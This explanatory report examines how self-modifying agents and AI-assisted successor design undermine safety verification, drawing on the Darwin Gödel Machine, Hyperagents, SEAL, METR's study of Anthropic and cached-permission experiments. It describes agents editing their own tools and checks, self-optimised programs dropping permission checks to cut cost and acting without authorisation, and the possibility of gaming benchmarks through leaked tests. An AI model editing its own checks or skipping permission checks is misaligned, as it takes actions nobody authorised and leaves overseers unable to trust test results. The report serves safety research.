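# Self-modifying AI and AI-designed successors: what happens to safety verification

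## What safety verification assumes about the system it examines

Safety verification means producing evidence, by proof, test, inspection or monitoring, that a system has a particular safety property under stated conditions. In artificial intelligence, the system is often an agent, which combines a large language model with a scaffold (also called a harness). The scaffold is the ordinary code, prompts and tools that let the model edit files or call other software. Developers have usually treated such an agent as a finished product. They train the model, freeze its weights (the numbers it learned in training), write the scaffold, test the agent and release it.

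Some agents now keep changing after they are built, by saving lessons from earlier tasks, rewriting their own tools, or generating data for their own further training. AI systems also help to design the models that replace them. Research on the safety of such agents has grown quickly. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) drew on a pool of 683 papers from security, machine learning and neighbouring fields. In practice, however, most agent systems still depend on people to revise their memory rules and tighten their code after a failure, according to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026).

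Evidence that one version of a system is safe is not automatically evidence about the next. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* that current safety methods mostly certify snapshots. They consider this coherent for agents whose way of learning stays the same, but incomplete for agents that can rewrite it. Their position paper is supported by a small synthetic study, so it shows that this approach can fail, but not that it commonly does. The premise they criticize is nonetheless easy to find in the standard account of verification.

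### The five parts of a verification claim

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, describe a verifier that takes a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and a property Φ, and outputs whether S satisfies Φ in E. If the answer is no, the verifier usually also provides a counterexample, a recorded run in which the system violates Φ. Some tools provide a proof when the answer is yes. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) writes the task without E as M ⊨ P, "the model M satisfies the property P", and explains that engineers add E because it makes them write down their assumptions about the environment.

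Outside mathematics, engineers put such claims into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four components: the argument, the evidence, the objective (that the system is safe enough, and not merely that it followed a standard) and the scope. Neither scheme has a separate place for whoever decides that the evidence suffices. That place matters once a system can alter its examiners or help to build them, and with it a verification claim has five parts:

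- a system, meaning one exact version of the model and its scaffold;
- a specification, the exact statement of the property;
- operating conditions, under which the property should hold;
- evidence;
- a judge, the person, program or model that accepts or rejects the evidence.

Formal proof is one of four sources of evidence for safety verification. It shows by deduction that every possible behaviour of a modelled system meets the specification. It has succeeded with demanding ordinary software. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) cites the CompCert compiler and the seL4 microkernel (the core of an operating system) as examples, but also reports substantial scepticism at an expert workshop about extending the method to AI.

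In behavioural testing, examiners run the system on a chosen sample of tasks and record what it does. If 500 independent runs show no violations, the violation rate on tasks of the same kind could still be as high as about 0.6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

Inspection means examining a model's numerical activity or its chain of thought, the text it writes while reasoning towards an answer. Inspection can uncover a cause that no test triggered, provided the examiner can interpret the activity or text.

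Monitoring checks each action a deployed system takes and can flag or block those that break a rule. It covers conditions that no tester foresaw, but only as the system acts or afterwards.

### Levels at which a system can change

The shallowest changes are to memory and prompts. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, give the example of a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches, identifies the habit, and adds to its standing prompt an instruction to run the tests first. Changes to scaffold code go further. The agent rewrites a tool, or the loop that controls when the tool runs, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that evolves coding agents. Both kinds of change leave readable text. Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, count this as an advantage because engineers can compare two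 versions of a prompt or program directly, whereas tracing a difference in behaviour to a difference in weights can take new controlled experiments.

The next level of self-modification is changing the model's weights. *SIA* (2026) describes a system that updates its model's weights as well as its scaffold, and contrasts it with Hyperagents, an earlier system that edits only its scaffold. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes weight updates as slower and more stable, and scaffold updates as faster and easier to reverse.

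A change to the training procedure alters how later weights come about. In another variant of Pu and colleagues' coding agent, the agent leaves its prompt alone and revises the rule that selects examples for its training; in a further one it revises the procedure that proposes such rules. They write the general process as

(Bₜ₊₁, Uₜ₊₁) = Uₜ(Bₜ, hₜ₊₁, Fₜ₊₁),

where h is the learned behaviour, B the choices that govern learning, F the feedback, and U the procedure that revises B. U stands on both sides, so one accepted change to U affects how every later change arises. A behavioural test on the day of such a change may find nothing, because the behaviour that the new procedure will produce does not exist yet.

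Architecture is the layout of a model's computation: its layers, connections and form of memory. An automated search might replace some layers with a different kind of memory. (*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) uses the word for the harness and workflow, which count as scaffold here.) The last case is a wholly new successor. A developer trains a new model from scratch with code partly written by an older model, and the new model takes over the older one's work. Little or nothing then remains of the system the examiners approved.

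### Self-modification, retraining and AI-assisted design

Self-modification is a system's lasting change to the parts of itself that determine its later behaviour. In ordinary retraining, people choose the data and the objective, start the run and decide whether to release the result. In AI-assisted architectural design, AI systems propose, build or select the structure of a new model, while people still decide some or all of the steps. The change applies to a different system from the one that proposed it. Most cases can be classified by who originated the change and which system carries it afterwards.

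Pu and colleagues add a stricter test for recursive self-improvement, a loop in which each version of a system helps produce a better one, which then contributes more to the next. Under their test, the system must also revise the rule it uses to search for improvements and use the revised rule in later rounds. AutoML, the automated search for learning algorithms and settings, revises learning choices without a person but doesn't meet this test because its search rule stays fixed.

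Researchers disagree about whether a system still counts as self-evolving if a human can veto its changes. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) defines a self-evolving loop as one without a human veto, while Wei et al. and Pu et al. allow for human approval. The looser definition is more useful for verification, because an agent that rewrites its tools and waits for someone to click "accept" has still changed its tools, however much protection the approval gives.

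It is harder to say whether an agent modifies itself when it saves a note that changes what it does later. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) defines self-modification in a way that would probably exclude this case. In its model, each action is a pair, aₜ = (ǎₜ, πₜ₊₁), consisting of a move in the world and a choice of policy for the next step. A policy maps the agent's whole history to its next action. Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent's choices shift as it gathers experience, is therefore not self-modification, because one unchanging policy already covers every history. A saved note could likewise be treated as part of the history, which would leave the policy unchanged.

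Work on present-day agents separates modification from ordinary operation at a lower level, in logs, instructions and memory. Wei and colleagues hold that appending logs under fixed rules does not revise a harness, but that learning reusable procedures can. Pu and colleagues distinguish a reminder that serves only the current submission from an instruction that the agent retains. Chen and colleagues observe that the same content may be harmless as temporary context, unsafe as a persistent memory, and critical as a workflow rule.

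An agent might write one note that records a result, "ran the payment tests at 14:02, three failed", and another that gives an instruction, "the payment tests are slow, skip them". If later runs load the second note and follow it, then for an examiner's purposes the agent has modified itself, because nobody tested an agent that skips those tests. One can still hold, with Everitt and colleagues, that the policy never changed. But the note is then part of the operating conditions, and the examiner needs evidence covering every note the agent might write, which moves the work to another part of the claim without reducing it.

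### Six assumptions

Verification practice leans on six assumptions about the system, the judge and the people around them.

1. The system that people examined is the system that runs. Seshia and colleagues note that in most traditional applications S is "precisely known": a C program, or a circuit in a hardware description language. For a system that learns, they write, verification has to account for future changes or proceed step by step as the system changes.

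2. The judge can reason reliably about a system as capable as itself or more so. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, shows where this bites. It may rewrite any of its software, including the part that searches for proofs, once it has proved the rewrite useful. It must therefore vouch for a successor whose powers of proof may exceed its own.

3. Changes are few enough that a small error rate suffices. A gate is a procedure that accepts or rejects each proposed change before it takes effect. One that wrongly passes 1 per cent of harmful changes may serve well for a handful of releases a year. Faced with a thousand harmful proposals, it lets about ten through.

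4. Examiners know the internal structure. Formal methods presuppose that one can infer what a program does from its source code. As *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) points out, the design of a learning system determines how it learns and not what it will learn. Reading a chain of thought has its own structural premise, that the model reasons in text, and latent reasoning, which stays in a model's internal numerical states, removes it.

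5. The judge is independent of the judged. Wei and colleagues build this into their definition: the agent may revise its internal checks but not the final assessment. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) lists safety evaluation under a changing judge among its open problems.

6. People can understand a change before it takes effect. Wei and colleagues warn that users may struggle to track changes as they accumulate, and that temporary workarounds can turn into standing rules.

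### The case for simply testing again

An experienced engineer may find all this exaggerated, because software and models have always changed and safety engineers long ago built their methods around that. A team that ships a new build every week also tests again every week. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the formal safety case to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and describe it as a document that runs from the start of development to decommissioning. They write that one of the field's most basic principles is that safety evaluation continues after release.

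Changes made by an AI system are convenient in some ways. A developer can test the changed version as a copy before it replaces anything, and can quickly restore an old scaffold. Repeating a measurement after the change can also reveal a serious deterioration. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* reports that the unsafe completion rate of SEAgent, an agent that operates software through the screen, rose from 39.5 per cent to 55.3 per cent on the RiOSWorld benchmark after it evolved.

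This view proposes the right remedy, but it would be enough only under several conditions. Every lasting change, even a saved note, would have to trigger a new test before it took effect. The tests would have to cover everything the change altered, including how the system handles conditions that the old version dealt with but nobody had listed. The changes could not be able to affect the tests or the judge, and the system would have to behave the same way under test as in use. Testing would have to keep up with the changes, with an error rate low enough for the number of them. Any harmful change that passed the tests would also have to be reversible, along with its effects. That is not always possible. Wei and colleagues point out that rolling back software does not heal an injury caused by a robot or recover a missed window for medical treatment.

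A weekly release of scaffold code that people wrote and reviewed can plausibly meet these demands. An agent that accepts hundreds of its own edits, including some to its own checks, does not meet them by default, so its developers have to show that it does.

### A coding agent that edits its own tool

Suppose a coding agent has a tool for writing files. Before each write, the tool checks where the path actually leads on the disk and refuses anything outside the project folder. Examiners run 500 tasks, find no write outside the folder, and approve the agent. The agent, told to save time, then edits the tool so that it checks each subfolder only once and reuses the result, while the agent's weights and prompts stay the same.

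| Part of the claim | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| System | Model, and a tool that checks every write | Same model, different tool code |
| Specification | No write outside the project folder | Unchanged |
| Operating conditions | Subfolders may change between writes | Subfolders must lead to the same place after their first check |
| Evidence | 500 clean runs | 500 clean runs of the old version |
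| Judge | A test program that reads the tool's log | The same program, reading a log that the edited code writes |

*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* ranks tool edits as shallow, shallower than changes to control flow and much shallower than changes to weights. But this edit, only a few lines long, affects four of the five parts.

Running the 500 tasks again restores only some of the evidence. If no task replaces a subfolder midway with a link to somewhere else on the disk, the edited tool passes all 500 and the new condition goes unnoticed. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar edit, a stored permission check that passes the full initial test suite but becomes unsafe when the service later changes how it grants permission. The judge needs a different fix, which is a record of file writes produced by something other than the agent's own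 code, such as the operating system.

Monitoring may also need to change. If an alarm goes off at any write without a check immediately before it, then after the edit it would go off at nearly every write, and the operators would have to redesign it or switch it off. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) gives the general rule that how far a modification reaches determines which assumptions people must validate again, including those of the runtime guard.

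## How AI systems now change themselves and help design their successors

The coding agent with the edited file tool is a made-up example, but working systems make similar edits. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own tools and workflow over many generations. It is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which requires a proof for each change. Zhang and colleagues consider such proofs impossible in practice for most changes, so their system relies on test scores instead.

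### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The system starts with a single agent built around a frozen language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent has one tool for running shell commands and another for editing files. The editing tool is deliberately crude and can only show or overwrite a whole file. Each cycle has five steps.

1. The program picks a parent from the archive, which holds the first agent and its surviving descendants.
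2. A second language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a software engineer.
3. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code, which produces a child.
4. The program tests the child on 10 coding tasks, then on 50 more if it can still edit code. Only strong candidates go on to a further 140.
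5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it enters the archive. Otherwise the program discards it.

The choice of parent in step 1 is random but weighted. For an agent with benchmark score αᵢ (from 0 to 1) and nᵢ working children, the weight is

wᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(αᵢ − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + nᵢ),

and the chance of selection is that weight divided by the sum of all the weights. An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5, which drops to 0.1 once it has four. A childless agent that solves a fifth of its tasks gets about 0.05, so it will occasionally have a turn. This matters because the best route is not always uphill. In the main run, the line of descent leading to the best agent included two versions that scored below their own parents.

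A child agent enters the archive if it works and can edit code, even if it is worse than its parent, and no step tests it for safety. This is reasonable for a search, but being in the archive is no evidence that an agent is fit for use. Wei and colleagues likewise distinguish between preserving a candidate in an archive for further search and adopting it, which requires a separate decision to run it on later tasks.

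In step 2, the diagnosing model sees the benchmark's private tests for the failed task, which the coding agent never sees while it is being scored. This is a weakness because the system could raise its score by writing the answers into the agent's code. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and edits by hand and found no sign of this.

### What the scores support

After 80 cycles, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the test tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. The improvement came from ordinary engineering changes that let the agent view and replace parts of a file, make several attempts at a task, and use a language model to choose the best attempt. The agent used a model from 2024, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the best closed-source agents of 2025 still scored higher.

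A second benchmark, Polyglot, covers several programming languages and gives a better idea of how much such scores overstate the selected agent's improvement. The score rose from 14 to 38 per cent on the 50 tasks used during the search, but from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. The improvement is real, but the gain was about a third smaller once the agent faced tasks that had played no part in selecting it.

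Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. When the original agent made every edit, so that improvements to later agents could not improve the editing, the SWE-bench score still reached 39 per cent. Most of the 30-point rise therefore did not require self-improvement in the strict sense. When the system kept only its latest version instead of an archive, the score reached just 23 per cent. The full run took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000, against about $10,000 for each reduced version.

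The improvement from the evolved code also depended on which model ran it. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19 per cent of a 200-task SWE-bench sample and the evolved agent solved 59.5 per cent. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the score rose only from 23 to 33 per cent. Testing a scaffold edit with one model therefore does not establish its effect with another.

The agent could change its tools, prompts and workflow, all written in Python. The model's weights, the benchmark, the rules for choosing parents and keeping children, and the sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) stayed fixed. The team imagined agents that rewrite their own training scripts but did not build any. The system changed up to 80 times, while the evaluation code remained outside the code that the agents were told to edit.

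### Other changes to the scaffold

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes SICA, an agent that also solves coding tasks and edits its own code, but builds on the best version so far instead of sampling a varied archive. Zhang and colleagues imitated this approach by always choosing their highest-scoring agent as the parent, and reached 39.7 per cent on SWE-bench. They did this within their own system, so the comparison tests the selection rule and not SICA as a whole.

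Some later systems change themselves more often. Ren and colleagues describe Live-SWE-Agent, which modifies its scaffold, particularly its tools, while it works. The version that finishes a job may therefore differ from the one that started it, and tests run between jobs would miss any versions in between.

Scaffold edits can have large effects. Wei and colleagues tested a method that revises both the runtime code and the written instructions around a model. It raised the small model GPT-5.4-nano's score on SpreadsheetBench, a set of spreadsheet tasks, from 29.89 to 77.58 per cent. The much stronger GPT-5.5 reached 76.20 per cent with a method that revised only its instructions. These results make it hard to dismiss a scaffold edit as a minor change that needs no new evidence. They do not show that the small model is better value, because the comparison did not equalize costs.

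### Changing the method of improvement

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents cannot alter the human-written procedure that turns a failure into a proposed edit. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) removes that restriction. A hyperagent is a single editable program with a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that rewrites the whole program, including itself. In the earlier system, getting better at coding helped an agent edit itself, because self-editing is a coding task. Getting better at grading mathematics doesn't help in the same way, so a system that works on other subjects needs another way to improve its editing.

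The experiments tested the hyperagents on coding, predicting whether conferences would accept papers, and writing reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. On coding, the hyperagents did about as well as the older system. On paper review, their score on held-out papers rose from 0 to 0.71. The first agent scored 0 because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning the right format.

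A transfer experiment bears more directly on whether the method of improvement itself got better. The team took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robotics, froze their meta agents, and gave them 50 attempts to produce a good grader of Olympiad mathematics. They measured success by how far the best new grader outscored the one it started from:

| What the team carried over | Median gain after 50 attempts |
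|---|---|
| Nothing (original meta agent and task agent) | 0.00 |
| Evolved task agent only | 0.10 |
| Evolved meta agent only | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent, the part that makes changes. Evolved meta agents had given themselves a tracker to compare scores across generations and a memory to record which edits had failed and why. This is good evidence that an AI system can improve its own method of improvement in ways that carry over to a new subject.

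There is much less evidence that such gains build on one another. With self-modification on and 200 attempts allowed, hyperagents with earlier experience scored 0.64 on the mathematics task and those without it scored 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. Earlier experience seems to have helped the hyperagents improve faster more than it raised the score they could eventually reach. The researchers say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

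The team kept the model, the tasks and the evaluation fixed throughout. It also fixed the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments, but reports preliminary trials in which the system could revise that rule. The team kept the outer loop fixed partly for safety, and notes that this limits how far the system can modify itself.

### Weights, algorithms and architectures

Changes to weights are harder to inspect afterwards, and experimental systems now automate some of them too. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger et al., 2025) describes SEAL, a system that lets a model write its own training examples and, in some tasks, choose settings for the training run. Ordinary fine-tuning then updates the weights. An outer training loop rewards the model for writing examples that lead to better answers later. The model therefore decides much of what it will learn, but people still design the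 learning algorithm. An examiner can read the examples, but they do not reveal everything the update did to the weights.

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, searches for algorithms. Language models propose variations on a program, an automatic evaluator scores them, and the search continues from the better ones. AlphaEvolve found a faster version of a low-level routine used to train Gemini, the family of models it runs on. Google DeepMind said this cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. AlphaEvolve had therefore helped to produce its successors, but the gain was small and the problem had an exact measure of success.

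*AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes the most prominent claim about architecture. Its system, ASI-Arch, proposed designs, wrote the code, trained the models and analysed the results. The paper reports that 1,773 experiments, using about 20,000 hours of processor time, produced 106 new designs for linear attention that outperformed existing ones. Linear attention needs less computation than the standard mechanism a language model uses to relate the words of a text to one another. The models tested had at most a few hundred million parameters, far fewer than frontier models, and an advantage at that size may vanish in a larger one. The evidence also comes from the team's own training runs, not an independent reproduction. It supports the claim that AI can run a small architecture search from start to finish, but not that AI has designed the architecture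 of a leading model.

### How much AI speeds up work at Anthropic

Published experiments reveal little about how companies build their largest models. The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its researchers examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published a report on 5 November. According to extracts in the newsletter thezvi, the researchers saw test scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and staff surveys. They also held about 15 interviews.

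METR estimated that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged the speed-up on well-specified tasks to be about twofold, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of it, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) stresses that METR considers this figure very uncertain. If the contributions are simply added, Anthropic would still have moved at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help.

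AI systems help design their successors mostly by assisting human researchers. One researcher told METR that people could "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks", as quoted by Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers organization 80,000 Hours. METR concluded that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training, but saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

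Staff gave much higher figures for their own productivity. Users of the best internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and faster individuals do not make a whole company faster by the same factor. METR (2026) had raised similar doubts in a May review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, where it criticized the sample size and framing of a staff survey and said the survey's results provided little evidence about the level of risk.

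### Disputes over the estimate

The philosopher Toby Ord estimates a speed-up of about 1.4 from the same scores. According to Rodriguez, Ord reasons that one of the models, Claude Mythos, came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump. If the jump is treated as a single step, the slope around it is less steep. Ord's figure falls just below METR's confidence interval, but that interval covers only statistical error within METR's way of fitting the line, not the choice of method. The figure is within the wider range that METR gave for its overall judgement.

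The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the main part that the public could see. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material from the report, which was originally about 100 pages long, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The removed material includes most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure. METR says that this evidence made it take the twofold estimate more seriously, but outsiders cannot check whether the evidence justified that.

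Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That may be a good reason, but the public still cannot examine most of the evidence behind METR's independent assessment, which makes the assessment weaker support than it would be if the evidence were open.

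METR also raised the concern that the index may overstate progress on messier work because it consists of tasks that are easy to grade. It added that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Anthropic's acceleration also looks smaller when compared with other companies' models than with its own past, perhaps because Anthropic was catching up. However, Rodriguez reports that METR reran the analysis with different methods and sets of benchmarks, and almost every version gave a result near twofold.

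A speed-up of 1.4 to 2 times therefore seems well supported for tasks of this kind, but how much of it is due to AI is much less certain. The estimate is also relevant to a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which Rodriguez says the company has since reported crossing.

### How much research AI leads

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure depends on ratings from models in the same family as Claude. It also measures the share of the work and not its importance, which makes it compatible with METR's finding that people still make the main autonomous contributions to training.

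According to The Indian Express, OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" on an AI researcher, a model that can advance deep learning and alignment by March 2028. This is a goal, so it does not show how much research OpenAI's models lead today.

### Which levels are already automated

| Level of change | What AI systems already do | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, prompts and scaffold code | Find a fault, write the edit, test it and build on it | The benchmark, the search rules and whether to deploy the result |
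| Procedure for improvement | Rewrite the procedure that proposes edits, in experiments | The model, the tasks and the evaluation |
| Weights | Write training data and trigger updates, in experiments | The learning algorithm and the starting model |
| Architecture | Propose, build and test small models | Which designs to scale up |
| New frontier model | Assist with most research and lead some of it under supervision | The overall research process and the most important stages of training |

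Automation is most complete where a change is easy to test and undo. At the scaffold level, a program can already run the whole cycle for weeks without a person approving each edit. No published evidence shows AI completing the corresponding cycle for a frontier model on its own.

Examiners therefore have to check many scaffold edits, each small enough to read, and occasional new frontier models, each of which replaces nearly everything that earlier tests examined. If METR's central estimate is right, measured capability now changes about twice as much in a year as it did before, so safety tests repeated every six months would leave as much change between them as yearly tests once did.

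## Whether a test result for one version holds for the next

The first of the six assumptions is that the system that runs is the same one people examined. Taken literally, this fails as soon as an agent edits itself, because every edit makes a different program. Much of the earlier evidence may still hold, though. For example, rewording an error message does not normally cast doubt on a test of file permissions.

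A guarantee still holds after a change in two cases: the change left untouched everything the evidence relied on, or someone has produced the evidence again for the new version. The first case is easiest to show when the evidence is a proof, because a proof lists its premises. For example, if a proof that an agent cannot write outside its folder relies only on the operating system's permission settings, the proof still holds after an edit to the agent's prompt. A behavioural test has no such list. Each run exercises the model, the prompt, the tools and the outside services together, and a pass may depend on any of them.

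Producing the evidence again usually means repeating the tests. Wei and colleagues derive a rule for accepting revised scaffolds that requires fresh tasks each time, because an edit shaped by earlier test results may fit those tasks without being better in general. The rule still covers only the mix of tasks that the examiners sampled, and users may later ask for different ones.

### Three ways for a guarantee to lapse

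A guarantee may lapse because the system changed, as when the coding agent rewrote its file tool and the new version no longer checked every write. It may also lapse because conditions changed while the system stayed the same. For example, an agent approved to send invoices to a supplier's web address becomes unsafe if the supplier gives up the address and a stranger buys it.

A gap in the tests is hardest to notice when it was harmless until a new version began to depend on something the tests don't check. In the file-tool example, there was no need to test moving a folder halfway through a task until the edited tool began to rely on folders staying in place.

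These causes can combine. An optimised version may depend on something that is true today, pass every test, and become unsafe months later when that is no longer true.

### The cached permission

The most detailed experiment on whether a test result carries over to the next version is in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, which the first section cited for its example of a stored permission check. Its lead author is a different Zhang from the one who worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine.

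Each program in the experiment must establish that it has permission before it carries out a protected action. A language model acts as the editor and writes two new versions of a program in each generation, under instructions to reduce running costs and follow all the permission rules. The editor never changes. The test streams mix requests with events such as revocations, and a separate log records what each program actually did. A program counts as fully correct only if it also completes the work it has permission to do, so it cannot qualify by refusing everything.

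Checking with the service whether a permission is valid takes 12 units, and carrying out the action takes 1. The original program, which the researchers call the founder, checks every time, so each request takes 13. An editor can reduce this by using the version number of the token each permission belongs to, which takes only 1 unit to read. The new program stores the result of its first check and checks again only when the version number changes. A repeated request now takes 2 units, and the program passes the full set of tests.

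After four generations the researchers introduce a new rule, which differs between the two forms of the task. In one, a resource can now receive a classification that the token does not cover. In the other, a permission can now depend on a grant further up a chain, and withdrawing that grant ends the permission without changing the token's own version number. The optimised program finds the old number, reuses its stored answer and acts without permission, while the founder queries the service and stops.

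Zhang and colleagues ran 72 of these histories, 24 with each of three editors. When the new rule arrived, 22 of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised took unauthorised actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs took none but tended to miss permitted work, and Qwen3 Coder's stayed correct. All 72 founders remained fully correct.

The comparison with the founders makes this convincing. They faced the same new rule and had passed the same tests, so the failures came from what the optimised programs had begun to depend on. The rate of 22 in 24 is not an estimate of how often real services change in ways that defeat a shortcut, because the researchers designed both rules to leave the local version number unchanged.

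### Old scores that keep a bad program in use

When the system tested its current program and new edits against the updated rules, it replaced the unsafe programs at the first selection. The outcome was different when the system chose from an archive using stored scores.

A further experiment used two existing search systems: OpenEvolve, an open-source program for evolving code, and one that borrowed three functions from the Darwin Gödel Machine. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 edited the programs in 48 histories, and the new rule took effect after eight edits. In 22 of the histories, selecting programs by their old scores kept the same unsafe program in use up to the hundredth edit, even though the archive already contained a correct one.

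For example, in one recorded history, a program from the third edit had a stored score of 0.108 because the old rule rewarded low resource use. Under the new rule, its score would have been zero. The archive also held correct programs from the ninth and thirteenth edits, but the system never chose them because their stored scores were lower. When the researchers recalculated all the scores, the system immediately switched to the program from the thirteenth edit, without writing any new code.

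Refreshing the scores had the same effect across the experiment. After 60 edits, all 48 histories ended with fully correct programs on the original tests, compared with 7 of 48 under the old scores. Zhang and colleagues also kept a set of independent tests, with new combinations of events, out of the search. Three of the 48 refreshed histories ended with programs that were still unsafe on these tests, and 2 more ended with programs that missed permitted work. One of the unsafe programs stored a separate answer for each request but only one version number for all of them. Checking request A updated the number, so the program then treated its old answer for request B as current.

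A repair may not last either. On the independent tests, the code in one edit history was correct at edit 20, unsafe at 63, correct again at 68 and unsafe again at 93, each time because of a new piece of code.

### Testing the program that runs

Using an archive requires choosing which program to run and which program (the parent) to edit next. Every future version descends from the parent, but testing only the parent may not be enough. Zhang and colleagues tried all four combinations on the 72 histories: testing neither program, only the one to run, only the parent, or both.

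| What had to pass the current tests | Unsafe programs in use at the end | Fully correct programs at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 22 | 32 |
| The parent only | 22 | 32 |
| The running program only | 0 | 72 |
| Both | 0 | 72 |

Testing only the parent removed unsafe code from the editing process but had no effect on which program was running. In 123 of the 132 cases in which the system put an unsafe program into use, it already had a new proposal that passed the current tests. When the system tested only the running program, it often edited unsafe parents, but the programs it ran were still safe according to the original tests. On the independent tests, 2 of the 72 final programs from this arrangement were unsafe, compared with none when both the parent and the running program had to pass.

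An auditor therefore cannot treat a clean test record for the development branch as evidence about the deployed version. The auditor needs to know which program is answering requests and when it last passed the current tests.

### When every proposal fails

A gate can also detect that a program is faulty and still leave it running. Suppose the running program and both proposed replacements fail the current tests. Many people would write the gate to reject the replacements and keep the running program, even though it failed too.

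To isolate this decision, Zhang and colleagues took 42 failed programs and applied two rules to the same proposals and test results. All of GPT's proposals failed in 6 cases, and all of Sonnet's failed in 8. The rule that kept the current program left all 14 unsafe. The rule that fell back to the founder made all 14 safe, and the editor could still go on looking for a more efficient repair.

A longer follow-up found 346 occasions on which an unsafe program stayed in use after full testing had begun. Each time, the system had rejected all the proposals and rerun the old code. All but one came from Qwen3 Coder, so a better editor makes the problem rarer, but developers still need to decide in advance what runs when no proposal passes.

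A fallback version must pass the current tests, not just the ones it passed earlier. When the permission rule changed, the researchers looked up the latest program in each of 72 histories to have passed the full old test suite. Under the new rule, 20 of these programs were unsafe and another 15 failed in other ways. In a separate test with 24 histories, a new requirement broke every stored program, including the founder. The only safe option left was to pause until the editor produced a program that passed, which took one generation in 23 histories and two in the other.

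Recovery also depends on which program is edited. Of 42 failures by three weaker editors, 14 were still unsafe after six generations of editing the failed program, compared with 1 after six of editing the founder. Most of that difference came from Qwen3 Coder, while GPT and Sonnet repaired nearly everything from either starting point.

### How much of the improvement survives

Full testing still allowed edits that cut running costs, which matters because developers would have a strong reason to avoid it if it blocked every useful edit. The main cost study followed 288 histories over 12 generations, with four kinds of permission task and the three weaker editors. With full tests from the start, all 288 final programs were correct and cost 43.4 per cent less to run than their founders. With partial tests for the first three generations and full tests afterwards, the saving rose to 60.9 per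 cent, but only 193 of the 288 were fully correct.

Part of the larger saving therefore came from skipping necessary checks and was not a real improvement. In the consent tasks, 60 of the 61 changes from safe to unsafe behaviour under the partial-test scheme coincided with a drop in cost. Optimising for lower cost will tend to produce such edits.

These percentages leave out the cost of testing. If each version handles only one batch of routine work before it is replaced, testing costs more than the optimisation saves. At 100 batches per version, the total including testing is about 63 per cent of the founder's running cost. Safe self-modification is therefore less economical when versions are replaced more often.

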